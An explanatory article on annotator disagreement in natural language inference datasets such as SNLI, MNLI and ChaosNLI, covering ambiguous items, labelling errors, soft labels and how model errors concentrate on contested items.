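# Ambiguous Labels and Real Errors on Contested Training Examples

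## What is a contested training example?

A contested training example is an item that attentive people label differently. Most machine-learning systems that sort things into categories learn from items that people have labelled, usually with only one label kept for each item. For a question such as whether a photograph contains a bird, this loses very little information, since almost everyone gives the same answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts such questions with ones like whether a comment is toxic, on which careful people still disagree. If a model's answer to a question of the second kind differs from the recorded label, standard scoring counts it as an error, regardless of which was right.

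Annotators are the people who supply labels. The gold label is the one researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. It is usually the majority label, the one most annotators chose, though sometimes an expert sets it. An item's label distribution is the share of annotators behind each label, and this information is lost when only the gold label is kept. Plank uses the term human label variation for the differences that remain among conscientious annotators. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts differing labels as variation when annotators have valid reasons for them, and defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction.

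Labels can also come from another model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) train a small model on gold labels, use it to label new items, and then train a larger, more capable model on those labels. The small model is the weak supervisor, its outputs are weak labels, and the larger model is the strong student. This setup stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues note that errors in the weak labels depend on the item rather than occurring uniformly at random.

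To decide which weak labels to believe, researchers keep a trusted set, a small collection of carefully labelled items. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use one to estimate how often items with each true label receive each wrong one, and correct the training on the untrusted labels accordingly. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, mark each weak label individually as right or wrong by whether it matches the gold label. They then train a small network to predict that mark from the weak model's internal activations, and keep only the weak labels with high scores. Their tests use multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles, where it is fairly safe to assume that each item has one correct answer. That assumption isn't safe for contested items, where a defensible weak label that differs from the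 gold label is marked as a mistake and the network learns to give similar labels low scores.

### Two items with the same vote

Researchers have studied annotator disagreement unusually closely in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, an annotator reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether another, the hypothesis, is true given the premise ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or undetermined ("neutral").

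*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 such pairs built from photo captions. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators each chose a label, giving five labels per pair including the one from the worker who wrote the sentence. A pair received a gold label if at least three of the five matched. All five matched for 58 per cent of these pairs, and no label was chosen three times for 2 per cent.

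The finished corpus doesn't show whether a gold label had three votes or five. For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 new labels for each of the items they chose whose gold label had only three votes. Two items with the same original vote received very different distributions of new labels.

In the parachute item, the premise is that a person attached to a huge parachute is gliding at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. In the headphones item, the premise is that a woman in jeans and a tan top is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music.

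| Item | Five original labels | Gold label | 100 later labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | Entailment | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| Headphones | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | Entailment | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

Entropy puts a number on how evenly the votes spread. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the votes are unanimous, 1 when they split evenly between two labels, and log₂ 3, about 1.58, when they split evenly among all three. For the later headphones votes, H = −(0.93 × log₂ 0.93 + 0.07 × log₂ 0.07) ≈ 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. The later parachute votes give exactly 1. Both items had an entropy of 0.97 on the original five votes, so the old data could not distinguish them. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items where all five original annotators had agreed, Nie and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.31.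 With enough readers, the headphones item looks almost as settled as an item that nobody contested, though on the other label.

A label with 7 per cent support would win three votes out of five only about 0.3 per cent of the time if all five votes were independent draws. But the author's vote was not independent, since the author wrote the hypothesis to fit a label that the task prescribed. SNLI lists the author's label first, and if ChaosNLI preserves that order, workers wrote both hypotheses to fit "entailment" and the four other annotators split two against two on each. At 7 per cent support, two entailment votes in four come up about 2.5 per cent of the time. ChaosNLI took its SNLI items from the close votes in a development set of 10,000, so it should contain some flukes of this size. A different crowd and slightly different instructions may also have contributed.

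### Three explanations of a mismatch

If a model labels the headphones item "neutral", that counts as an error against the SNLI gold label, even though 93 of 100 screened annotators gave the same answer. The gold label is probably wrong, because someone wearing headphones may be listening to a podcast or to nothing, and the ChaosNLI instructions reserved "entailment" for statements that are definitely correct.

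The same answer on the parachute item needs a different explanation because the item is ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is acceptable under the instructions given. A reader who takes the hypothesis to mean only that the parachute makes the descent safe will call it entailed. A reader who thinks it also implies an escape from danger, or that gliding for pleasure isn't falling to safety, will call it undetermined. The annotators split evenly between these two labels.

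If the model had answered "contradiction" to either item, it would simply have been wrong, because none of the 100 annotators chose that label and no obvious reading of the text supports it. Accuracy against the gold label counts all of these answers the same way.

Vote shares can support one explanation over another, but they don't settle the matter. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) describes items in which the hypothesis is likely but not certain given the premise. The headphones item is like this. In one of the paper's own examples, a speaker calls something absurd, Sir James nods, and the hypothesis is that Sir James finds it absurd. That inference is about as loose as the one from headphones to music, yet 63 of 100 annotators chose "entailment" and 35 chose "neutral". The seven dissenters on the headphones item could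 therefore have been answering as they would in conversation. But the instructions said "definitely", and by that standard "neutral" is the better label for both items.

With weak labels, a mismatch can occur in more places, because the weak supervisor's label can differ from the gold label and the strong student's prediction can differ from the weak label. The same three explanations are possible for each mismatch, with the weak label taking the place of the gold label in the student's case.

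### Four causes of disagreement

Ambiguity is a property of the text. Jiang and de Marneffe worked with items from MNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws on conversation, fiction, government writing and other genres. In one item, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough, although some forty thousand people once squeezed into it. The hypothesis is that the venue doesn't hold many people. Three annotators chose "entailment", two chose "contradiction" and none chose "neutral". Whether forty thousand counts as many depends on a comparison that the premise doesn't specify, so rereading it more carefully would not help.

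A difficult item, by contrast, has one correct label that many people miss. In another MNLI example, the premise is that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk themselves think it sounds convincing. The premise doesn't specify whose opinion it is. But the two sentences share most of their words, and 68 of 100 annotators chose "entailment", while 27 chose "neutral". Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, regard judgements driven by this kind of verbal overlap as more likely to be errors than real differences in interpretation. If they are right, the majority is wrong here, and adding annotators, which helped with the headphones item, would only make the mistake look better supported.

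Sometimes the instructions are at fault because they leave a choice open. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the label is "neutral" if they may describe two boats. Choosing one rule for the whole corpus doesn't work well. If annotators don't assume a shared event, almost nothing except sweeping universal claims can be contradicted, but if they do, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's sandwich at lunch.

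SNLI addressed this by tying both sentences to one photographed scene. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) points out that the labels in SNLI and MNLI still presuppose that premise and hypothesis refer to the same things, and that the correct label can change without that presupposition. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MNLI, expresses doubt that untrained annotators could follow explicit rules about this. After a round of piloting, however, it reports unexpectedly high agreement, nearly as high as SNLI's. So annotators can converge on a convention that nobody has fully written down. A model trained or tested under a different convention will appear to make errors on items that it handles consistently.

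The remaining explanation is carelessness. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of their validation work, deleted it, and afterwards admitted only about 30 trusted workers. Ordinary slips are harder to catch. In an item from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment" and another "contradiction", but each rejected their own reasoning when they saw it again at least a month later. That left "neutral", which fits because the premise gives no upper limit. Even this case is not entirely clear-cut, because two of the other three annotators accepted the argument for "contradiction" that the annotator who wrote it had rejected.

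Carelessness is a poor explanation of the parachute vote. Nie and colleagues excluded anyone who failed any of five easy test items. They also mixed items with known answers into the work and blocked people whose accuracy on them fell below 75 per cent. Average accuracy on these items levelled off at around 92 per cent. Slips alone would therefore produce about seven stray votes in a hundred, as on the headphones item, but not the fifty on the parachute item.

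The causes of disagreement also combine. In one MNLI example, the premise is that a park established in 1935 was given Corbett's name after India became independent, and the hypothesis is that the park used to be named after Corbett. "Used to" suggests that the name has since changed, which the premise doesn't support, and there is no set date at which to judge the claim. Annotators split 36, 34 and 30 among the three labels. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and stress that they interact. They also cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency is presumably inattention, and some may be real uncertainty about an open question. Jayaweera and Dorr knew of no established method for distinguishing disagreement caused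 by the text from disagreement caused by the guidelines or the annotators.

### What each explanation implies for training

If the model is wrong, the gold label should stay, because training has to correct the mismatch. If a weak label is wrong, someone should replace or drop it before the student learns from it.

A wrong gold label needs correcting because training on it pushes the model away from the right answer. If the label is in a trusted set, it also makes correct weak labels look wrong. This is a practical problem even on tasks with clear answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that their filter often recovers the best label where the official one is suboptimal.

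When several labels are defensible, replacing one with another is still arbitrary, so the form of the label has to change. One option is a soft label, which gives each label a probability, so that the parachute item becomes half "entailment" and half "neutral". Classifiers commonly train by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where q is the target and p the model's own probabilities. If the target is "entailment" alone, the loss keeps falling until the model is certain of "entailment", even though people are evenly divided on the item. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of the two labels a probability of one half. Another option is to record the set of acceptable labels. Plank also lists the more traditional responses, which are to aggregate the votes into one label or to discard items with low agreement.

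The choice also depends on the cause of the disagreement. Clearer instructions and a fresh round of labelling can resolve the disagreement over the boats but not the one over the stadium. Careless votes should be removed before anyone computes a distribution. A soft label would itself be a mistake for the Salisbury item, since it would train the model to put 68 per cent of its probability on an answer that the premise doesn't support.

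## Is disagreement between annotators more than carelessness?

One or two careless answers can split a vote of five, so a divided vote is weak evidence that an item is ambiguous. With many more answers per item, carelessness and real disagreement should look different. Careless answers should scatter around the answer most people would give, while different readings of a sentence should produce separate clusters of answers that reappear with a new group of annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for this pattern in natural language inference (NLI).

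### Fifty ratings for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. The other three cover newswire, machine-generated common-sense hypotheses and templates aimed at particular linguistic phenomena. No sentence was longer than 20 words. Unlike the pairs in ChaosNLI, these weren't selected for close votes, so they are a better guide to what ordinary datasets contain.

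Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each pair with a slider. The left end meant that the hypothesis was definitely false given the premise, the right end that it was definitely true, and the middle that it could be either. The slider matters because a forced choice can create disagreement. Suppose everyone thinks a hypothesis is about 80 per cent likely. If they have to choose between "entailment" and "neutral", some will choose the first and others the second, even though they all believe the same thing. With a slider, they should all give roughly the same rating.

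To remove careless workers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 people whose ratings correlated unusually badly with those of everyone else who rated the same pairs. If anything, this makes disagreement harder to find, since someone with consistently unusual readings would also correlate badly. They also dropped 37 workers with fewer than 15 usable ratings, and then any pair with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, since some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

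### One bell curve or several

If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve centred on that answer. A harder item might have a wider curve, but still only one. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the others, of which there were 29 on average. The first model was a single normal curve. The second was a mixture of normal curves,

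p(x) = Σ wₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

where each component k has its own centre μₖ and width σₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The fitting procedure chose the number of components and was free to settle on one. They then calculated how much probability each model gave to the ten held-out ratings (the log likelihood), and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

A made-up example shows why the mixture can do better. Suppose half the ratings cluster around −1 and half around +1, each half with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best single curve is centred on 0, where almost no ratings fall, and has a standard deviation of about 1.04. It gives a held-out rating of +1 a density of 0.24, while a mixture of two curves gives it 0.66. If the ratings really came from one curve, a second component would mostly fit noise in the training ratings and wouldn't help predict the held-out ones. Pavlick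 and Kwiatkowski checked this by forcing extra components onto pairs that seemed to need only one, and the models often overfit.

For most pairs the two models did equally well, so most pairs had a single consensus. Where the models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-out ratings better. About 20 per cent of pairs had a second component with a weight above 0.2, and few had more than two sizeable components. One of the divided pairs depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and another on whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true.

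So noise around a single answer poorly explains the disagreement on a sizeable minority of pairs. The 20 per cent is not a count of ambiguous items, though, because a normal curve captures only some kinds of noise.

A weight above 0.2 doesn't by itself show that the second component is a separate peak. If one rater in five clicks at random and the rest answer carefully, the ratings form a narrow peak on top of a wide, low spread, and two curves fit that shape better than one. Two curves also fit better when ratings pile up against one end of the slider. The filtering makes the first problem less likely, and the examples that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski plot do have two distinct peaks.

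### Adding context

Annotators may disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which readers then fill in differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on new items. They took premise sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by swapping one word for a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the premise inside its full paragraph.

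The variance of the ratings rose as raters saw more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about what people do on a particular canal, a larger group leaned towards "contradiction" and a smaller one stayed near "neutral".

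Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory because a paragraph takes more mental effort to read, and overloaded raters would give more scattered answers even if they all understood the text the same way. They put more trust in how much the mixture improved on the single curve, since random inattention should spread the ratings out without dividing them into groups. That improvement rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but the further rise to 0.22 for paragraphs wasn't significant. The step from words to sentences therefore seems to add real disagreement, while the extra variance with paragraphs could come mostly from the effort of reading them. Neither measure provides evidence that context reduced disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski guess that single words have conventional default readings, and that a longer text gives people more room to reason about the speaker's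 purpose and the world.

They also checked whether a model's output probabilities already capture this kind of disagreement. They trained a copy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, on each dataset's single labels. They then compared its probabilities with the human ratings on the 289 pairs where the original label, the new majority and BERT's prediction all matched. Even on these pairs, their cross-entropy measure averaged 0.37, compared with the 0.03 expected if the human ratings had come from BERT's own probabilities. BERT nearly always spread its probability over several labels on the newswire dataset, but typically put almost all of it on one label on SNLI. Its probabilities thus depended more on the dataset than on how people divided over a given item. This 2019 result comes from a model of that time trained on one label per item, so it provides little evidence about newer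 models or other ways of training.

### Where the splits come from

The mixture test can detect a division among annotators but not its cause. Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 ChaosNLI items, plus 60 MNLI items on which no three of the five original annotators agreed, and identified ten sources of disagreement. These sources lie in the meaning of the sentences, the instructions or the annotators' habits. The table gives a few of their examples, lightly shortened.

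| Source | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4 / 76 / 20 |
| Same person or not | Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir, Nur Jahan's husband, was Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
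| Question as hypothesis | Do you have small kids? | Do you have any children? | 65 / 33 / 2 |
| Small addition | 58 per cent of the company's beds lie empty | 58 per cent of its beds are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| Small addition | You can hire windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv | You can hire it there all year round | 7 / 93 / 0 |

The task is poorly suited to questions, which are neither true nor false. There is no agreed definition of when one question contradicts another, so annotators have to improvise. "What changed?" assumes that something did, so "Nothing changed" can look like a contradiction, but a reader who doesn't treat a question as a claim will label the pair "neutral". When one sentence adds a few words to the other, the label depends largely on how central those words seem. Nearly all annotators ignored "said the report", while hardly any ignored "all year round".

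The most common source of disagreement is an inference that is probable but not certain, like the one from Sir James's nod to his opinion. In the first round of 400 items, Jiang and de Marneffe found this to be the only source for 29 per cent of the items where they found any. Word meaning alone accounted for another 17 per cent. A possible second reading doesn't always split annotators, though. On a quarter of the items with small additions, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label.

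Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that a label distribution can mean different things. When 63 of 100 people say that Sir James's opinion follows from his nod, each of them may be moderately confident, and the vote share roughly reflects that shared uncertainty. In the Nur Jahan item, a reader who assumes that both sentences refer to the same term of office can be certain of "contradiction", while one who allows for two terms can be equally certain of "neutral". The shares then show how many people made each assumption, and no individual has to hold a belief of that strength. If annotators answered on a slider, their ratings should form one cluster in the first case and separate clusters in the second.

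These categories come from linguists who inspected the items, and a plausible source of disagreement isn't necessarily the actual cause. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), no earlier work is known to have measured the share of the variation in NLI labels that formal features of meaning explain.

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 native English speakers label 122 MNLI items and explain their choices, with at least ten people on each item. The resulting dataset is called LiveNLI. In one item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One annotator chose "entailment" because "most pundits"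 could well be a very large number. Another chose "neutral" because "most pundits" might mean two out of three. Others assumed the following was large and asked whether air strikes were the reason for it.

These readers disagree about what the hypothesis is mainly claiming, which linguists call the question under discussion. Jiang and colleagues found this source of disagreement in 28 of the 122 items. They also found 16 cases in which people gave the same label for very different reasons, so a unanimous vote can hide a difference in interpretation. In one, a speaker is sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose "contradiction" because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because somebody who hates dead winter foliage probably loves summer.

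The explanations also give some direct evidence about carelessness, since only six of the 1,415 responses revealed that the annotator had misread the sentences. The true number is probably higher, because a misreading shows up only if it affects what the person writes, but it would have to be far higher to explain most of the variation. Jiang and colleagues even found variation on 12 items where all five original annotators had agreed. In one, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Some annotators now chose "entailment", reasoning that museums attract crowds. The wording of the instructions may be partly responsible, because LiveNLI annotators judged whether the hypothesis was "most likely" true, a looser standard than the "definitely" in the ChaosNLI instructions.

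### How far better instructions help

In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave the same 100 sentence pairs to three teams of three graduate students. One team had SNLI's instructions, one had more detailed instructions covering problems such as whether the two sentences refer to the same thing, and one had little more than the label names. The researchers had marked half the pairs in advance as likely to be controversial.

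| Instructions | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Detailed | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Almost none | 50.8 | 38.9 |

Instructions clearly helped, but more detailed ones did very little for the controversial pairs. In one of these pairs, a man is holding a small animal in one hand, and the hypothesis is that he is holding a big one. It is hard to write a rule for how big an animal must be to count as big. The team with almost no instructions rated the task easiest but agreed the least, so annotators' confidence is a poor sign that they share an interpretation. Each team had only three people, so small differences between the scores don't mean much.

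### Labelling as measurement

Psychologists and survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to labelling. They model the tendency of annotator i to label item j correctly on occasion t as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is its difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendencies and σᵢⱼₜ is passing circumstances such as tiredness. For tasks on which people can legitimately differ, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable interpretation of that item.

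They tested the model on VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 NLI items, explained their labels and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. The table shows how much each source contributes under three definitions of the outcome, measured in standard deviations in log-odds. A value of 0.74 for items means that an item one standard deviation harder than average has about twice the odds of an error.

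| Source of variation | Label differs from consensus | Annotator later rejects own explanation | Judge accepts an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Judge | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of annotator and judge | – | – | 0.48 |
| Context | 0.22 | – | – |

Differences between items are the largest source of variation when an error means a departure from the consensus, but nearly all the structured variation is between annotators when it means a conflict with their own later judgements. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model of individual truths better than one of a single shared truth.

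The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Their own criterion for individual truths is that the variances for annotators and pairings should be much larger than the variance for items. In the last column, those variances (the squares of the figures above) are 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. The judges differ a lot, but a strict judge and a lenient one may understand the sentences the same way. The pairings also include annotators judging their own explanations, which they may accept more readily than other people's. Four annotators are very few for estimating how much people vary.

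The context figure deserves even less weight. Chew and colleagues scored each annotation under two rules, one based on the label alone and one that also considered the explanation. They treated the two scores as separate occasions, although nobody labelled the items twice. The 0.22 therefore reflects a difference between scoring rules, not tiredness or distraction.

Other work supports the more modest claim that annotators differ in stable ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that VariErr's annotators use the three labels in different proportions, and that some pairs of annotators agree more than others. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) found that models predict labels better when they include each annotator's general leaning towards particular labels. Including how each annotator responds to particular kinds of content did not improve predictions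 further. This is consistent with the stable differences being mostly general habits, although subtler differences may need more data to detect.

### Does a stable split make both readings valid?

Disagreement alone doesn't show more than carelessness. If a new group of annotators would reproduce a split, independent slips can't explain it, but the two sides could still have different habits, one of them mistaken.

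The Nur Jahan item shows how this can happen. "Neutral" and "contradiction" are both defensible, depending on whether the two sentences refer to the same term of office. But 24 of 100 annotators chose "entailment", even though the premise describes her father, not her husband, as Prime Minister. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that annotators may overlook mismatched content here, as they do small additions. These annotators had passed the ChaosNLI screening, so slips are unlikely to explain all 24 votes, and another hundred people would probably produce a similar figure. The votes seem to reflect both a legitimate disagreement and a shared mistake, and repeating the annotation wouldn't separate the two.

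Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might agree consistently because both give too much weight to words the sentences share, or because both know something the others don't. They describe their method as "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation.

Researchers don't always agree on which habits are mistakes, either. In 2022 Jiang and de Marneffe classed ignoring small additions and being swayed by shared words as annotator behaviour, and called both biases. A year later, the LiveNLI study replaced both categories with differences over the question under discussion, which makes them sound much more like legitimate readings. This seems fair for the empty hospital beds, since a reader can reasonably take the claim to be about the beds and not about who reported them. It is harder to defend for the Salisbury item, where the hypothesis is about what the townsfolk think.

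The dispute is partly about what NLI should measure. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski adopt an early definition on which a hypothesis follows if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true. The standard is then what people actually infer, so it is hard to call a very common inference a mistake. Other researchers have wanted rules that specify in advance which inferences count, and under a strict enough rule the 97 people who accepted "said the report" were all wrong. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the divided pairs they show as legitimate disagreements. That judgement is reasonable for those examples, but the mixture test could not have established it.

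Explanations help because they show whether an annotator had a reason, but the reason can still be a bad one. One LiveNLI annotator chose "contradiction" for the Stephanopoulos item, reasoning that a single event wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight. That answer isn't careless, but the premise contains nothing about how quickly he gained his following. Somebody still has to compare the reason with the text and the instructions before accepting the label.

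## Do models err on the same items that divide people?

Models make more mistakes on items that divide people. Nie and colleagues measured this with ChaosNLI, for which they collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items. But the gold label is itself unreliable on these items, so even a model that always gave the most popular answer would seem to fail on some of them.

### A hundred labels for each item

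ChaosNLI draws on three development sets, the labelled collections that researchers use to compare models. It takes 1,514 items from SNLI, 1,599 from MNLI and 1,532 from abductive NLI. In abductive NLI, annotators read the start and end of a short story and pick the more likely of two accounts of what happened in between. In one example from *Chaos NLI*, the page that accompanies the data (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), Ruth is playing video games and then wins the game easily. Of 100 people, 58 thought it more likely that she had started a new game, and 42 that she had challenged a friend to golf.

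Nie and colleagues chose the SNLI and MNLI items because the votes on them were close, so those two parts can't show how common contested items are. For the abductive part, they used a whole development set.

The screening of annotators had to use items that hardly anyone disputes, or it would have penalised people with reasonable minority views. Nie and colleagues gathered 50 labels on each candidate test item and kept the item only if more than 95 per cent of the labels matched. For the SNLI and MNLI parts, about 40 per cent of applicants failed the entrance test, and Nie and colleagues later blocked 14 per cent of workers for low accuracy on further test items.

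The new majority differed from the gold label on 25 per cent of the SNLI items and 32 per cent of the MNLI items. These items make up at least about 4 and 5 per cent of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. The shares might be higher because ChaosNLI leaves out items with four or five matching votes, and some of their majorities might change too. In the abductive part, where each original label came from one person, 11 per cent of the labels changed.

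Nie and colleagues then tested nine models, all BERT or close relatives from the following year or so. They sorted the items by entropy into five groups of roughly equal size. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the group with the most agreement to about 0.5 in the group with the least, where most models did little better than always guessing the most common label. The abductive items show the same decline, so the decision to pick items with close votes can't have caused it.

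Items with close votes also account for a large part of a model's total errors. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that RoBERTa-large, one of the stronger models in both studies, matches the gold label on 91.8 per cent of SNLI's development set and 89.6 per cent of MNLI's, which leaves roughly 820 and 1,040 errors. In ChaosNLI, the same kind of model missed the original gold label on about 380 of the SNLI items and 520 of the MNLI items. The two papers trained their models separately, so the comparison is rough, but about half of the errors appear to fall on some 15 per cent of the items.

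### How much of the overlap is arithmetic

Take an item on which 60 per cent of people favour one label and 40 per cent favour another. If p is the share behind the popular label, five independent annotators give it two votes or fewer with probability

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

With p = 0.6, this is 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317, so the majority of five people misses the popular label 31.7 per cent of the time. With p = 0.9, it misses the label less than 1 per cent of the time.

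A model that always chose the most popular label would thus match the gold label on 68 per cent of the first kind of item and 99 per cent of the second. It would seem to make errors more often on contested items, even though it always agreed with the majority of people.

Choosing only the close votes makes this worse. A three-to-two vote for the popular label has probability 10p³(1 − p)², and one against it has probability 10p²(1 − p)³. Their ratio is p to 1 − p, the same as for a single vote, because the other four votes cancel out. The gold label on such an item is therefore only as reliable as one randomly chosen annotator.

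| Share of people behind the popular label | Chance that a majority of five misses it | Chance that it lost, given a three-to-two vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.7% | 40% |
| 70% | 16.3% | 30% |
| 80% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10% |

The SNLI part of ChaosNLI fits this fairly well. Its items have an average entropy of 0.80. At that entropy, an item with two competing labels has about 24 per cent of people choosing the less popular one. By the argument above, about 24 per cent of the original majorities should then have changed, and 25 per cent did. The match is approximate because an average entropy doesn't convert exactly into an average vote share, but it suggests that small samples alone can explain the changed majorities.

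It also affects how to interpret the models' scores. Somebody who always gave the new majority label would match the old gold label on 75 per cent of the SNLI items and 68 per cent of the MNLI items. The best models scored 75 and 67 per cent.

In one MNLI item, the premise describes a figure as the most reliable, if conservative, estimate of cases closed in 1999, and the hypothesis describes it as an actual verified number. The original annotators chose "entailment" by three votes to two, so BERT-large's prediction of "contradiction" counted as wrong. But 67 of the 100 later annotators also chose "contradiction".

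### Errors that more votes don't excuse

If this were the full explanation, the models' errors should mostly disappear once the majority rests on 100 votes. When 60 per cent of people favour a label, a majority vote of 100 people misses it less than 3 per cent of the time, even if ties count as misses. Nie and colleagues made the comparison needed to test this. They recruited a separate group of annotators, collected another 100 labels for each of 200 sampled items from each part, and scored that group's majority labels as they would a model's predictions.

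| Part | Who answered | Match with original gold label | Match with new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Second group of people | 78% | 94% |
| SNLI | Best model | 75% | 79% |
| MNLI | Second group of people | 66% | 86% |
| MNLI | Best model | 67% | 64% |
| Abductive | Second group of people | 89% | 97% |
| Abductive | Best model | 85% | 85% |

The best model looks about as accurate as 100 people when scored against the original labels, but it falls well behind when scored against the new majority. On the MNLI items, the second group scored 86 per cent and the best model 64. With 200 sampled items, the figure for people could be off by about five points, far less than the 22-point gap. Chance in votes with few voters can therefore explain why models lose points on contested items, but many of their answers there also differ from what most people would say.

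The MNLI gap probably overstates the models' mistakes, however. All nine models matched the new majority less often than the original label on MNLI, but more often on SNLI. Nie and colleagues note that the MNLI majorities shifted from "neutral" to "entailment". In one item, someone sees Adrin's hands cocking two pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire them. The original annotators chose "neutral" by three votes to two, but 94 of the 100 new ones chose "entailment". Models trained on MNLI's original labels may have learned a stricter standard for entailment that the later annotators didn't apply. That explanation doesn't work for SNLI, where the gap is still 15 points.

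Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, help locate the excess errors. They scored each answer on ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI items by the share of annotators who had chosen it, so always choosing the most popular label would earn the highest possible score. Their RoBERTa-large models came close to that score on the least and most contested items but fell short of it on those in between.

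On the most contested items, reaching the ceiling proves very little. A model that answers either "entailment" or "neutral" on the parachute item scores 0.5, the maximum possible score. The shortfall on moderately contested items is more informative. On these items, people clearly favor one label without being unanimous, and the models often choose a label with much less support. If contested items contain real model errors, most of them are probably among these items.

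### Fourteen tasks with newer models

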